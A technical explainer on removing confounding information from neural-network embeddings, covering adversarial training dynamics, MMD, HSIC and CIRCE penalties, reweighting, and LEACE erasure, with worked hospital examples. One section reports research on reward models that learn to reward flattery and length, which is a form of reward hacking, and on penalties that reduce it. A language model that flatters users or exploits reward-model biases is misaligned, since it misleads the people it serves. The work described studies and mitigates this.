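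In a test on photographs of 38 faces lit from five directions, the person was the target and the lighting direction was the confounder. A new classifier identified the direction in 40% of the images, compared with 57% for the usual objective, and both methods identified the person 89% of the time. Guessing among five equally common directions would give 20%, so a good deal of information remained. The figures for the usual objective appear to come from an earlier paper, so the two classifiers may not have been equally strong. On the Adult census data, accuracy at identifying the confounder was only about two points lower than with the usual objective, at 65.5% compared with 67.7%.

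This objective must change when the adversary is conditioned on the target. Among ill patients in the two-hospital example, an adversary that learns nothing from the embedding should give hospital A a probability of 80%, not 50%. The encoder should therefore minimise the divergence between the adversary's prediction and the proportions p(c|y). With the best adversary, the average divergence is exactly I(Z;C|Y), the within-class leakage.

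### Why does training go round in circles?

Even a simple adversary and a simple encoder may never settle. Let the embedding be a for scans from hospital A and −a for scans from B, with the same one-weight adversary as before. If a and w have the same sign, the adversary favours the correct hospital for every scan, and if they have opposite signs, it favours the wrong one. Let s be the probability it gives to the wrong hospital. With λ = 1 and a step of size μ, simultaneous training changes the two numbers as follows:

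a ← a − μsw

w ← w + μsa

If training starts with a = 1 and w = 0, the adversary raises w and the encoder responds by lowering a. When a reaches zero, the embedding contains nothing about the hospital, but w is still positive, so the encoder keeps lowering a below zero. The adversary is now wrong about every scan and begins to lower w, and the cycle continues. Each step multiplies a² + w² by 1 + μ²s², so the point (a, w) spirals slowly away from the solution. A new probe could identify the hospital perfectly whenever a is not zero.

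Real networks have other terms in their loss and may not cycle this neatly. But the accuracy of Elazar and Goldberg's adversary fluctuated around 50% for most of training, and cycling could produce that pattern.

The entropy objective removes the overshoot in this example because the adversary's output has the highest entropy at a = 0, so the objective doesn't push the encoder past that point. Roy and Boddeti found the same in a small linear game that also included a target predictor. With the predictor's weight fixed at zero, training on the loss circled the solution, while training on the entropy converged.

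Another remedy is to solve for the best adversary at every step. In the example, w would then always have the same sign as a, and the encoder would always push a towards zero. Sadeghi, Wang and Boddeti (2020), in *Adversarial Representation Learning With Closed-Form Solvers*, did this with kernel ridge regression, a flexible method whose best solution follows from a formula. They tested it on CelebA, about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, with high cheekbones as the target and smiling as the confounder. Over five random starts, the results varied much less than with ordinary adversarial training, and the balance between target accuracy and leakage was better. To save computation, they solved for the adversary on each small batch, so it was the best one for that batch and not for the whole dataset.

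Ferber, Gupta and colleagues, in *Differentiable Optimal Adversaries for Learning Fair Representations*, used a logistic regression as the adversary and fitted it completely at each step. The encoder's gradient accounted for how the fitted adversary would change as the encoder changed. On health records with nine age groups as the confounder, they compared models from which a new logistic regression could correctly predict the age group less than 30% of the time. The best target accuracy was 82.0% with this method and the entropy objective, and 74.9% with the same objective and alternating training.

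This is a smaller success than it sounds, because an untreated network already met a limit of 32%. On COMPAS, the limits were between 98% and 100%, so those results are almost no evidence about removal. All the probes were logistic regressions, like the adversary. Solving for the adversary makes training steadier, but the guarantee covers only classifiers of the same type as the adversary.

### Adversary strength and several adversaries

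Raising λ does not reliably remove more of the confounder, and it can stop the network from learning. In Elazar and Goldberg's experiment on sentiment and race, raising λ from 1 to 3 increased the attacker's accuracy from 56.0% to 60.2%, and at λ = 5 the network no longer predicted sentiment better than chance. The tabular model above worked at λ = 25, so the usable range differs widely between networks. Penalizing a direct measure of dependence at least avoids the instability of training against an adversary.

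Using several adversaries can increase the pressure to remove the information without relying on one network. Five adversaries with different random initial weights lowered the accuracy of Elazar and Goldberg's attacker from 56.0% to 54.8%. Two adversaries raised it to 57.4%, and with ten the model could not learn the main task.

Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, suspected that such adversaries all learn much the same thing. They added a penalty that makes the adversaries' hidden layers orthogonal, so that each has to find a different trace of the confounder. They tested this on tweets, with sentiment as the target and dialect as the confounder. In the training data, 80% of happy tweets were in one dialect and 80% of sad tweets in the other, but the test data were balanced. They used a linear probe to measure how well the dialect could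 be predicted. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| | Sentiment accuracy | Gap in true-positive rates | Dialect from hidden layer | Dialect from output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 71.6% | 31.8 points | 85.6% | 70.1% |
| One adversary | 74.3% | 13.0 points | 84.3% | 61.5% |
| Three adversaries | 74.1% | 12.0 points | 85.3% | 63.2% |
| Three diverse adversaries | 74.5% | 8.4 points | 84.5% | 61.1% |

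Diversity among the adversaries reduced the gap in error rates and cut its standard deviation between runs from 3.8 points with one adversary to 1.8, but it removed almost none of the dialect information from the hidden layer. Han and colleagues partly attribute this to the pretrained network that supplied the inputs, which stayed fixed during training. The classifier became fairer because its final layer relied less on dialect, so the method helps someone who needs only this classifier but not someone who wants to share the embedding.

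In an exploratory test by Parikh and colleagues, using several adversaries appeared more effective. For edema on chest radiographs, the strongest probe for sex scored 0.961 on the untreated network and between 0.521 and 0.771 with three versions of an adversarial ensemble. The AUROC for edema fell from 0.840 to between 0.812 and 0.828. But three small networks that compressed the embedding without any adversary also lowered the probe's score, to between 0.554 and 0.803, with an AUROC for edema of 0.833. Some of the ensemble's apparent effect may therefore come from compression. The test used a single training run per setting.

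### Several confounders at once

Developers often want to remove more than one variable, and a separate adversary for each may not be enough. Suppose hospitals A and B have the same number of patients, half the patients at each are women, and the embedding is a single bit that equals 1 for women at A and men at B, and 0 for everyone else. An adversary predicting the hospital from this bit is right half the time, and so is one predicting sex. But anyone who knows a patient's sex can use the bit to work out the hospital.

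A single adversary that predicts the combination would detect this, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Two hospitals, two sexes and five age bands give 20 groups, and conditioning on a yes-or-no diagnosis gives 40. A dataset of 1,000 scans then has an average of 25 per group, and some groups will have far fewer. Separate adversaries need less data, but each adds its own λ and could make training unstable.

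### What can go wrong when the adversary is conditioned?

Conditioning avoids the pressure to remove the target, but the adversary then has to learn from smaller groups. Suppose 95% of patients at hospital A and 5% at hospital B are ill, with 500 scans from each. Only 25 of the 1,000 scans show ill patients from B. If batches of 32 scans are drawn at random, 44% of them contain none of these 25, so the adversary can't learn from those batches how scans of ill patients differ between the hospitals. Giving every group equal weight helps on average, but each of the 25 scans then counts 19 times as much as a scan of an ill patient from A, so a few unusual images can dominate training.

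The adversary can also memorise a small group. If the embedding has several hundred numbers, even a linear classifier can usually separate 25 scans from any others by exploiting accidental differences. The encoder then learns to remove those differences, which won't help with new patients. Small groups also make the results hard to judge. On Communities and Crime, where one group had fewer than 80 rows, the standard deviation of the equalized-odds gap between runs was 0.16 for Parikh and colleagues' conditional flow and 0.02 for the untreated network.

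Errors in the labels bring back part of the problem that conditioning is meant to solve. In the original example, with illness rates of 80% and 20%, suppose the adversary receives a diagnosis that is wrong for a random 10% of patients at each hospital, perhaps because another model predicted it. Among patients labelled ill, 97% at A are truly ill but only 69% at B. The true diagnosis therefore still helps to identify the hospital, and an embedding that contains nothing else has a leakage of

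I(Z;C|Ỹ) = H(C|Ỹ) − H(C|Y) ≈ 0.827 − 0.722 = 0.105 bits,

where Ỹ is the label with errors. Without conditioning, the penalty would be on 0.278 bits. Errors in a tenth of the labels thus leave more than a third of the pressure to remove the diagnosis.

Conditioning fails completely when the target determines the confounder. If every ill patient comes from hospital A and every healthy patient from hospital B, then H(C|Y) = 0. I(Z;C|Y) can't exceed H(C|Y), so it is zero for every embedding, even one that retains all the information about the hospital, and the adversarial term does not push the encoder to remove any of it. Testing for leakage within a class is also impossible, because no class contains patients from both hospitals.

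The signal is already weak before that point. If 99% of A's patients and 1% of B's are ill, H(C|Y) is 0.081 bits, about a ninth of its value in the original example, so the same λ exerts much less pressure. No choice of adversary can replace the missing cases. Developers need some ill patients from B or healthy patients from A, or outside knowledge of how the hospital affects an image. If only one combination is missing, say ill patients from B, developers can still train the adversary on healthy patients, as long as the hospital affects both classes the same way.

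### How should developers test the embedding?

The adversary's own accuracy is not evidence of removal. A better test starts after training, with the encoder frozen.

1. **Use new cases.** Compute embeddings for patients whose scans neither the encoder nor the adversary has seen. Divide them into sets for training the probes, choosing their settings and testing them, and keep all scans of one patient in the same set.

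2. **Rescale the embeddings and train several kinds of probe.** Rescaling makes faint signals easier to find. The probes should include a linear model, boosted decision trees and neural networks with hidden layers, at least one of them larger than the adversary. Choose the strongest on the validation set, because picking the best test result would exaggerate the leakage.

3. **Probe overall and within each class.** Compare the overall result with the label-only ceiling and the within-class results with chance. Report the number of cases for every combination of target and confounder, and treat a combination with only a handful as untested. If there are several confounders, probe for their combinations as well.

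4. **Run the same probes on other embeddings.** An untreated encoder shows how much information there was to remove, and one with an equally small embedding but no adversary shows how much compression removes. Report target accuracy alongside, since a constant embedding passes every probe.

5. **Repeat the training and report uncertainty.** A score near 0.5 is not enough if the test set is small. Parikh and colleagues required the upper confidence limit of the within-class AUROC to be no higher than 0.55. For edema, risk scores from the conditional flow had AUROCs of 0.510 to 0.515 and limits of 0.540 to 0.545, so all three runs passed. For an enlarged heart, the AUROCs were almost the same, 0.514 to 0.516, but the limits were 0.557 to 0.559 and all three failed.

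6. **If the encoder adds noise, probe the average of several embeddings of the same scan.** Averaging cancels the noise and can expose what it hid. In the exploratory edema tests, three noisy encoders passed when the probe received one embedding per image but failed when it received the mean or several embeddings.

Developers who plan to share the embedding need stronger probes than those who will only use their own classifier. The latter should also run the within-class probes on the classifier's output, which may contain much less information about the confounder than the embedding does.

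## Do dependence penalties work better than an adversary?

A dependence penalty replaces the adversary with a formula. At each training step, the formula measures how strongly Z and C depend on each other in the current batch, and the encoder and predictor both train to minimise

L_Y + λD(Z, C),

where D is the penalty. Without an opposing network, training is usually steadier. How much of the confounder disappears depends on the penalty, and a penalty on marginal dependence conflicts with the target just as an unconditioned adversary does.

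### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the embeddings of two groups. For two hospitals,

MMD = max over f of [mean of f(z) at A − mean of f(z) at B].

Each function f acts as an adversary that tries to give scans from A higher scores than scans from B. The functions come from a restricted set, which *Causal Representation Learning with Optimal Compression under Complex Treatments* (2026) defines as the unit ball of a kernel's function space. A kernel measures how similar two embeddings are. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel,

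k(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2σ²),

which is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ determines how quickly it falls, and the unit ball excludes functions that change too sharply at that scale.

The best f needs no training. At any point z, it is proportional to the average similarity between z and the scans from A, minus the average similarity between z and the scans from B. Substituting it into the definition gives

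MMD² = average similarity within A + average similarity within B − 2 × average similarity between A and B.

MMD is therefore an adversary limited to smooth functions and solved exactly on each batch. This prevents the circling described earlier. If the embedding equals a for scans from A and −a for scans from B, MMD² is 2 − 2exp(−2a²/σ²), and gradient descent on it always moves a towards zero.

Because MMD is restricted to smooth functions, it can miss differences that are small relative to the bandwidth σ. For the earlier embeddings of 0.01 and −0.01, which identify the hospital perfectly, MMD² is only 0.0004 at σ = 1. At σ = 0.01 it is 1.73, close to its maximum of 2. At σ = 0.001 it is almost exactly 2 and barely changes when the embeddings move, so the encoder receives almost no gradient, as with an overconfident adversary. Developers therefore combine several bandwidths or choose one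 using validation data.

An encoder can also overfit to the penalty. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021) warn in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* that MMD on the training data can underestimate the true difference between groups. They reject any model whose MMD on validation data is significantly above zero, then choose the most accurate of the rest.

### HSIC and distance correlation

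MMD compares two groups at a time, so 60 groups require 1,770 comparisons, and a continuous confounder such as age has to go into bins. The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) avoids both problems. For a batch of N scans,

HSIC = (1/N²) tr(KHLH),

where K contains the similarities between embeddings, L contains the similarities between confounder values, and H subtracts row and column averages. HSIC is large when scans with similar embeddings tend to have similar confounder values. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) interprets it as the MMD between real pairs of z and c and pairs drawn independently of each other. With Gaussian kernels and unlimited data, it is zero only if Z and C are independent. With linear kernels, it detects only covariance.

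Distance correlation uses distances instead of similarities and needs no bandwidth. Let P and Q be the matrices of distances between embeddings and between confounder values, with row and column averages removed. Then

dCov(Z,C) = √[(1/N²) Σ P_ij Q_ij]

dCor(Z,C) = dCov(Z,C) / √[dCov(Z,Z) dCov(C,C)].

If the embedding is 0.01 for every patient at one hospital and −0.01 for every patient at the other, the distance correlation between embedding and hospital is 1, its maximum. Multiplying all embeddings by the same nonzero number doesn't change it, so the encoder cannot lower the penalty by shrinking them.

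All three measures compare every pair of scans in a batch. A batch of 256 scans requires 65,536 comparisons, which take little compute compared with running the encoder. Noisy estimates from small batches are a bigger problem.

### Bounds on mutual information

Like a probe, an adversary gives a lower bound on I(Z;C). The bound here is H(C) − L_C, and it can be misleadingly low if the adversary is weak. *Invariant Representations from Adversarially Censored Autoencoders* (2018) derives adversarial training from this bound.

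*Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training* minimises an upper bound instead, so a low value does guarantee that little information remains. The argument starts from

I(Z;C) = I(Z;X) − I(Z;X|C),

which holds because the encoder computes Z from X alone. The last term is the information Z gives about the scan when the hospital is already known. To estimate it, the method trains a decoder that receives both Z and C and tries to rebuild X. If the decoder's log loss is L_X, then I(Z;X|C) is at least H(X|C) − L_X, and so

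I(Z;C) ≤ I(Z;X) + L_X − H(X|C).

H(X|C) depends only on the data. The encoder adds noise to Z, so I(Z;X) can be bounded too. The encoder and decoder now minimise the same quantity. Since the decoder already receives the hospital as an input, storing it in Z raises I(Z;X) without improving the reconstruction.

According to the study, its results matched or exceeded those of the best adversarial methods of 2018. The method requires a decoder that reconstructs the whole input. If the decoder reconstructs scans poorly, the bound is loose, and lowering the bound may do little to reduce the information about the hospital.

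### A test without a conflict

If the target and the confounder are unrelated, removing the confounder need not damage information about the target, so any failure must come from the method or its training. *Novel multi-omics deconfounding variational autoencoders can obtain meaningful disease subtyping* tests this case using gene activity and DNA methylation (chemical marks on DNA) from 2,547 patients with six types of cancer. The researchers added artificial confounders at random, trained autoencoders without cancer labels, and clustered the patients by their embeddings.

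The table shows how closely the clusters match the cancer types and the confounder, averaged over 50 runs. A score of 1 means identical groupings, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The penalty was the squared correlation between the confounder and each number in the embedding.

| | Cancer type: linear confounder | Cancer type: squared | Cancer type: categorical | Confounder: linear | Confounder: squared | Confounder: categorical |
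|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Adversary | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Correlation penalty | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Confounder given to the autoencoder | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

In all three cases, the penalty left less of the confounder in the clusters than the adversary did. The adversary preserved cancer type better when the confounder's effect was squared, but did worse than removing nothing when the confounder was categorical. With all three confounders present at once, agreement with cancer type was 0.37 for the penalty and 0.23 for the adversary.

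Giving the confounder C to the autoencoder worked best throughout. That design is close to the upper-bound method, since its decoder also receives C and another term keeps the embeddings near a fixed distribution. But cluster agreement is a weaker test than a probe, because an embedding can contain information about the confounder that doesn't affect the clusters.

### Conditional penalties

Once the target and the confounder are associated, the choice between marginal and conditional independence returns. In the two-hospital example, an embedding that holds only the diagnosis has

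MMD² = 0.72(1 − s),

where s is the similarity between the embeddings for "ill" and "healthy". The encoder can lower this penalty by moving the two embeddings closer together, so λ again trades the hospital against the diagnosis. In the experiments of Reimers and colleagues with crosses and squares, conditional versions of HSIC and of a mutual-information penalty were more accurate than the marginal ones.

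The simplest conditional penalty adds up the MMD within each class:

Σ over y of MMD²(p(z|y,A), p(z|y,B)).

The per-class penalty is zero for the diagnosis-only embedding, but it divides each batch into smaller groups. Makar and colleagues give the example of a batch of 16 when 10% of cases are positive, which leaves fewer than two positive cases, on average, for comparing the groups. In their tests on bird photographs at that batch size, models trained with the per-class penalty were much less accurate than models trained with their own method.

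A continuous target Y has no classes to separate, so conditional HSIC uses three regressions to estimate what Y predicts about Z, C and the two together. The two regressions that involve Z have to be rerun on every batch because the encoder changes. *DISCO* (2025) counts five settings for this penalty, including three bandwidths, compared with two for conditional MMD.

Pogodin, Deka and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning*, reduced the work to one regression before training. Their penalty, CIRCE, uses a result from 1980. Z is independent of C given Y exactly when

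E[g(Z) × (h(C,Y) − E[h(C,Y)|Y])] = 0

for all functions g and h with finite variance. The bracket is the part of h that the target does not explain. It doesn't involve Z, so it stays the same while the encoder trains.

For the two hospitals, let h be 1 at A and 0 at B. Its average is 0.8 among ill patients and 0.2 among healthy ones, which leaves these remainders:

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
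| Ill | 0.2 (400 patients) | −0.8 (100 patients) |
| Healthy | 0.8 (100 patients) | −0.2 (400 patients) |

If g picks out the ill patients, the remainders add up to 400 × 0.2 − 100 × 0.8 = 0, so the diagnosis-only embedding passes. If g picks out hospital A, they add up to 160, and the penalty detects the leakage.

The function h has to be able to depend on Y as well as C. Suppose the embedding is a bit that equals 1 for ill patients from B and healthy patients from A. With the h above, their remainders cancel (−80 + 80), even though the bit and the diagnosis together identify the hospital. If h is 1 only for ill patients from A, the healthy patients contribute nothing and the total is −80. CIRCE covers all such combinations with kernels:

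CIRCE = tr[K(M ⊙ R)] / N(N − 1),

where K, M and R contain the similarities between embeddings, between target values and between remainders, and ⊙ multiplies matrices entry by entry.

Pogodin and colleagues tested CIRCE on images of simple shapes, with vertical position as the target and horizontal position as the confounder. They compared it with conditional HSIC and with a simpler measure, the correlation between the residuals of the prediction and the confounder after regressing each on the target. When the association was linear, CIRCE and the simpler measure did about equally well, and both beat conditional HSIC. When the confounder entered the image through its square, CIRCE did best and the simpler measure did poorly, because a symmetric variable with mean zero is uncorrelated with its square. On photographs of faces, CIRCE did only slightly better than conditional HSIC. The tests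 included no adversary, so they don't show whether penalties work better than adversaries.

### Measuring conditional information from counts

If the target and the confounder each have only a few values, a penalty can do without kernels and regressions. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* averages the predicted probabilities of all patients with the same diagnosis and hospital, and calculates how far each hospital's average lies from the average for that diagnosis:

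Σ over y of p(y) × Σ over c of p(c|y) × KL(average for y and c ‖ average for y).

This estimates the conditional mutual information between the prediction and the confounder, treating the prediction as a random draw from the predicted probabilities. It does not directly limit what the embedding contains.

Matching averages is also weaker than matching distributions. Suppose half of A's ill patients have a predicted probability of 100% and half have 60%, while all of B's have 80%. The penalty for ill patients is zero, but a classifier with a threshold of 90% detects half of A's ill patients and none of B's. Parikh and colleagues found the same weakness when they matched only the average score within each class.

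Small batches tend to inflate the estimate. When predictions, targets and confounders are all yes-or-no, the expected excess is about 1/N in natural units for a batch of N, or 0.031 for a batch of 32. A real difference between A and B, with ill patients given an average predicted probability of 90% at A and 70% at B, adds only about 0.011. The formula applies to definite predictions, and averaging probabilities instead should reduce the error somewhat. The error at least tends to overstate leakage, whereas a weak adversary understates it.

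In tests on census, banking, criminal-justice and face-image data, this penalty generally gave a steadier trade-off between fairness and accuracy than the adversarial baselines. The advantage was clearest when leakage was close to zero.

### Why does rebalancing help?

Another way to ease the conflict is to change the data. Makar and colleagues give each case the weight

u(y,c) = p(y)p(c) / p(y,c).

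In the two-hospital example, the 400 ill patients from A each get a weight of 0.25/0.4 = 0.625, and the 100 from B each get 0.25/0.1 = 2.5. Each group then counts as 250 patients, as does each group of healthy patients. The diagnosis is now independent of the hospital, so an embedding that contains only the diagnosis satisfies both marginal and conditional independence. A marginal penalty therefore no longer pushes the encoder to remove the diagnosis.

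The two goals still differ for other embeddings. Hospital differences among ill patients can cancel opposite differences among healthy patients, so within-class probes remain necessary.

Makar and colleagues prove that the best classifier for the weighted data uses only the signal from the target, and that its expected loss stays the same when the association between target and confounder changes, as long as the target's prevalence is unchanged. The proof assumes that the target and the confounder both affect the input but not each other, and that the input fully reveals the signal. For linear classifiers, they show that forcing the unweighted MMD to zero rules out this classifier.

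They tested the method on chest radiographs, with pneumonia as the target and sex as the confounder. In the training data, 90% of the women and 10% of the men had pneumonia. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over five runs, on test data with the same association and on test data without it.

| | Same association | No association |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Weighting only | 0.86 | 0.69 |
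| Unweighted MMD | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Per-class MMD | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Weighted MMD | 0.85 | 0.75 |

Weighting and MMD worked better together than either did alone. The per-class penalty is the right one in theory but did no better than the unweighted marginal penalty, possibly because the groups within each batch were small. The ordinary network is a doubtful baseline. It should do well when sex predicts pneumonia equally well in training and testing, yet weighting raised its AUROC by 0.15 in that setting.

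Weighting cannot supply combinations of target and confounder that are missing from the data. It also gives rare combinations very large weights, as does an adversary that gives every group equal weight.

### A benchmark with and without rebalancing

Müller and Berens compared several methods on chest radiographs, with fluid around the lungs as the target and sex as the confounder. In the training set, 95% of the images showed either a patient of one sex with fluid or a patient of the other sex without it. The hardest test reversed this association. Zhao and Gordon's error bound implies that, with an association this strong, a prediction independent of sex can be right for at most 55% of the training cases.

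Apart from the adversary, Müller and Berens's methods split the embedding into a part that predicts the target and a part that predicts the confounder, and penalise dependence between the parts. For rebalancing, they repeated images from the rare combinations. The last two columns show how often a nearest-neighbour classifier correctly identified sex from the target part, or from the whole embedding for the adversary. This test used balanced data, so guessing gives 50%.

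| | AUROC, reversed association | AUROC with rebalancing | Sex identified | Sex identified with rebalancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal method | 0.46 | 0.84 | 85% | 67% |
| Unconditioned adversary | 0.64 | 0.72 | 69% | 61% |
| Distance correlation | 0.49 | 0.85 | 76% | 54% |
| Mutual-information estimator | 0.85 | 0.84 | 52% | 50% |
| MMD between the parts | 0.49 | 0.77 | 82% | 60% |

Rebalancing alone accounted for nearly all the improvement in AUROC. Adding distance correlation raised it by 0.01, well within the variation between folds, but left much less information about sex in the target part. On retinal scans with an artificial image filter as the confounder, the combination reached an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.90 for rebalancing alone.

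The mutual-information estimator did well without rebalancing, so a marginal method can work despite the conflict between target and confounder. Its weight may have been small enough to remove surplus information while keeping information about the target, as a small λ can with an adversary. Müller and Berens tuned the settings separately for each method, which may also have helped.

The estimator's success is not a point in favour of giving up adversaries, because it trains a second network too. This network, called a critic, learns to give high scores T to pairs of parts from the same image and low scores to shuffled pairs. The estimate is

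mean of T over real pairs − log(mean of e^T over shuffled pairs),

which, for any critic, is a lower bound on the mutual information when the averages cover the whole distribution. The critic trained on many batches for every update of the encoder. Training took 52 minutes on the radiographs, compared with 19 for the adversary and 14 for distance correlation, and more than eight hours on a set of small digit images.

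The benchmark's MMD results are little evidence of how well MMD works as a penalty on the confounder. Its MMD term measures whether the two parts of the embedding have the same distribution, not whether they are independent. Two identical parts have an MMD of zero even though each determines the other, and two independent parts with different averages have a large MMD. Makar and colleagues used MMD to compare the same embedding between groups, which does measure dependence on the confounder.

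### Subtracting the confounder inside the network

A related method subtracts the confounder's linear effect instead of penalising it. Metadata normalization fits a regression of each feature f on the confounders M, and passes only the remainder to the next layer:

r = f − Mβ.

The original version calculates β separately for each batch, so β is unstable when batches are small. *A Penalty Approach for Normalizing Feature Distributions to Build Confounder-Free Models* (Vento, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) makes β a parameter trained on all the data. It also includes the diagnosis in the regression to avoid attributing differences between diagnoses to the confounders.

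They tested this on 1,262 brain scans from three sites, covering four diagnostic groups, and treated site, age and sex as confounders. At a batch size of 20, the new version averaged 51.3% accuracy over the four groups, compared with 48.8% for the untreated network, 41.2% for the original normalization and 26.5% for an adversary. At a batch size of 240, the new version scored 51.9% and the original 46.2%.

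The adversarial method barely beat the 25% expected from guessing. Vento and colleagues attribute this to training against several confounders. Another likely cause is that the adversary wasn't conditioned on the diagnosis. One of the four diagnoses occurred at only one site, so removing site information also removed much of the diagnostic information. Only the normalization methods took the diagnosis into account. The comparison therefore doesn't show that subtraction beats a conditioned adversary. Subtraction also removes only linear effects, as does linear erasure of finished embeddings.

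### Penalties on reward models

Developers of language models often train a reward model to predict which of two responses people prefer, then train the language model to produce responses with high rewards. If people tend to prefer long or flattering responses, the reward model may learn to reward length or flattery. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) treats such features as confounders and penalises the MMD between rewards for responses with different values of the confounder, either over all responses (marginal) or separately for preferred and rejected ones (conditional).

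In the flattery test, the preferred response began with "Yes, you are right" in 80% of pairs, and the rejected response did in the other 20%. The first row of the table gives the share of test questions for which all 50 sampled responses contained the phrase. The next three rows give the accuracy of sentiment predictions for reviews that do not mention a concept, such as food, that was linked to positive reviews in training. Each of these figures is an average over three concepts. In the last row, lower scores mean less discrimination between demographic groups.

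| | Ordinary reward model | Marginal penalty | Conditional penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always flattering | 92.7% | 62.6% | 19.8% |
| Accuracy, Yelp reviews | 69.0% | 97.2% | 98.1% |
| Accuracy, film reviews | 74.4% | 87.9% | 60.6% |
| Accuracy, shoe reviews | 59.5% | 58.3% | 84.2% |
| Discrimination score | 0.121 | 0.058 | 0.084 |

Neither version was consistently better. The causal structure explains the result for flattery. The researchers added the phrase after they knew which response was preferred, so the phrase was related to response quality only through the label, and conditional independence was the appropriate goal. When raters read a response and prefer it partly for its length, the text causes the label, so marginal independence is usually the appropriate goal. The review results have no such simple explanation.

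For all nine concepts, a measure of concept bias was closer to zero with either penalty than with the ordinary reward model, and for eight of them it was closer with the conditional penalty than with the marginal one. The conditional penalty's lead on the film reviews means less, because the model trained with it was close to guessing there, and a model that guesses has little bias of any kind.

For length, both penalties gave better results than an ordinary reward model with a fixed deduction for long responses. Unlike a dependence penalty, a fixed deduction assumes that the bias always runs in the same direction. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) found the opposite bias in mathematics, where ordinary reward models gave longer answers markedly lower scores.

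## Can a finished embedding be cleaned without retraining?

Adversaries and dependence penalties usually work by changing the encoder, but many developers cannot change theirs. Weber, Ingrisch and colleagues (2023), in *Post-hoc Orthogonalization for Mitigation of Protected Feature Bias in CXR Embeddings*, studied a chest-radiograph model that outsiders could use only through a restricted interface, which returned 1,376 numbers per scan. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) describes the same difficulty for brain scans, where existing corrections for scanner differences need either hand-designed measurements or access to training. Users of a frozen model have neither, so they can only edit the embeddings it produces.

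### Linear erasure

The standard method is LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) introduced in *LEACE*. From a sample of embeddings with known values of C, it computes one fixed map:

z′ = z − W⁻¹PW(z − μ).

Here μ is the average embedding. The matrix W rescales the embeddings so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and P picks out the directions in which the rescaled embeddings covary with C. The map subtracts the component along those directions and undoes the rescaling. With two hospitals there is only one such direction, so an embedding of 768 numbers loses one dimension.

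After this edit, both hospitals have the same average embedding. Belrose and colleagues prove that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess, under log loss or any other convex loss, if and only if these averages are equal. To prove the "if" direction, they replace each scan's embedding with its hospital's average, which cannot raise a linear classifier's expected loss, by Jensen's inequality. If the averages are equal, every scan then gets the same score, which is a constant guess. Among all linear maps that equalize the averages, LEACE changes the embeddings least in mean squared distance.

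Suppose an embedding in the two-hospital example has two numbers, one for the diagnosis (1 for ill) and one for the hospital (1 for A). The table shows what LEACE and TC-LEACE, a version conditioned on the target, do to it.

| | Untreated | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, hospital A (400) | (1, 1) | (0.7, 0.5) | (1, 0.8) |
| Ill, hospital B (100) | (1, 0) | (1.3, 0.5) | (1, 0.8) |
| Healthy, hospital A (100) | (0, 1) | (−0.3, 0.5) | (0, 0.2) |
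| Healthy, hospital B (400) | (0, 0) | (0.3, 0.5) | (0, 0.2) |

LEACE makes the second number useless. It also lowers the first number by 0.3 at hospital A and raises it by 0.3 at hospital B, so its average is 0.5 at both despite their different illness rates. A logistic regression can no longer learn anything about the hospital, but a small decision tree can identify it perfectly, because −0.3 and 0.7 occur only at A, and 0.3 and 1.3 only at B.

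Real embeddings behave similarly. He and colleagues applied LEACE to the CelebA face photographs, using four image models and 85 pairs of attributes, with one attribute as the target and the other as the confounder. On the data used to fit LEACE, a linear probe for the confounder had an AUROC of exactly 0.5. On photographs of new people, linear probes averaged 0.538 to 0.554, depending on the model, and small neural networks averaged 0.863 to 0.903.

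The linear probes scored above 0.5 on new people because a finite sample gives only an estimate of the direction to remove. In rescaled units, the squared distance left between the group averages is roughly

(d − 1) / (n p(1 − p)),

for embeddings of d numbers and a fitting sample of n cases, a proportion p of which have the confounder. This error doesn't depend on how strong the original signal was, provided that the signal was large compared with the error. It does grow quickly when one group is small.

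Belrose and colleagues deliberately restricted themselves to linear erasure. They conjecture that no practical edit can block every nonlinear classifier without damaging the embedding, unless the process that generated the data is known in detail.

They tested LEACE on biographies, with profession as the target and gender as the confounder. An existing classifier's accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and its gap in true-positive rates between men and women fell from 0.198 to 0.084. A classifier retrained on the erased embeddings reached 78.1% accuracy, but its gap was 0.158. Giving men and women the same average embedding over the whole population does not guarantee equal error rates within each profession.

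### Why can't an embedding pass both linear tests?

He and colleagues prove that if the target and the confounder are associated, no embedding can have equal group averages both overall and within each class, unless it loses its linear signal about the target. The proof uses the law of total covariance. Let C be 1 for hospital A and 0 for B, and let q be the proportion of patients who are ill. Let μ₁ and μ₀ be the average embeddings of ill and healthy patients, and ρ₁ and ρ₀ the proportions of those patients who come from A. Then

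Cov(Z,C) = q Cov(Z,C | ill) + (1 − q) Cov(Z,C | healthy) + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀).

The first two terms on the right are linear leakage within each class. The third arises because the embedding reflects the diagnosis and more of the ill patients come from A.

Equal averages overall make the left side zero, and equal averages within each class make the first two terms on the right zero, so the third term must also be zero. Since the target and the confounder are associated, ρ₁ and ρ₀ differ, so μ₁ must equal μ₀. Ill and healthy patients then have the same average embedding, and no linear classifier can predict the diagnosis better than a constant guess. This is the linear version of the conflict that Smola and Smola proved for full independence.

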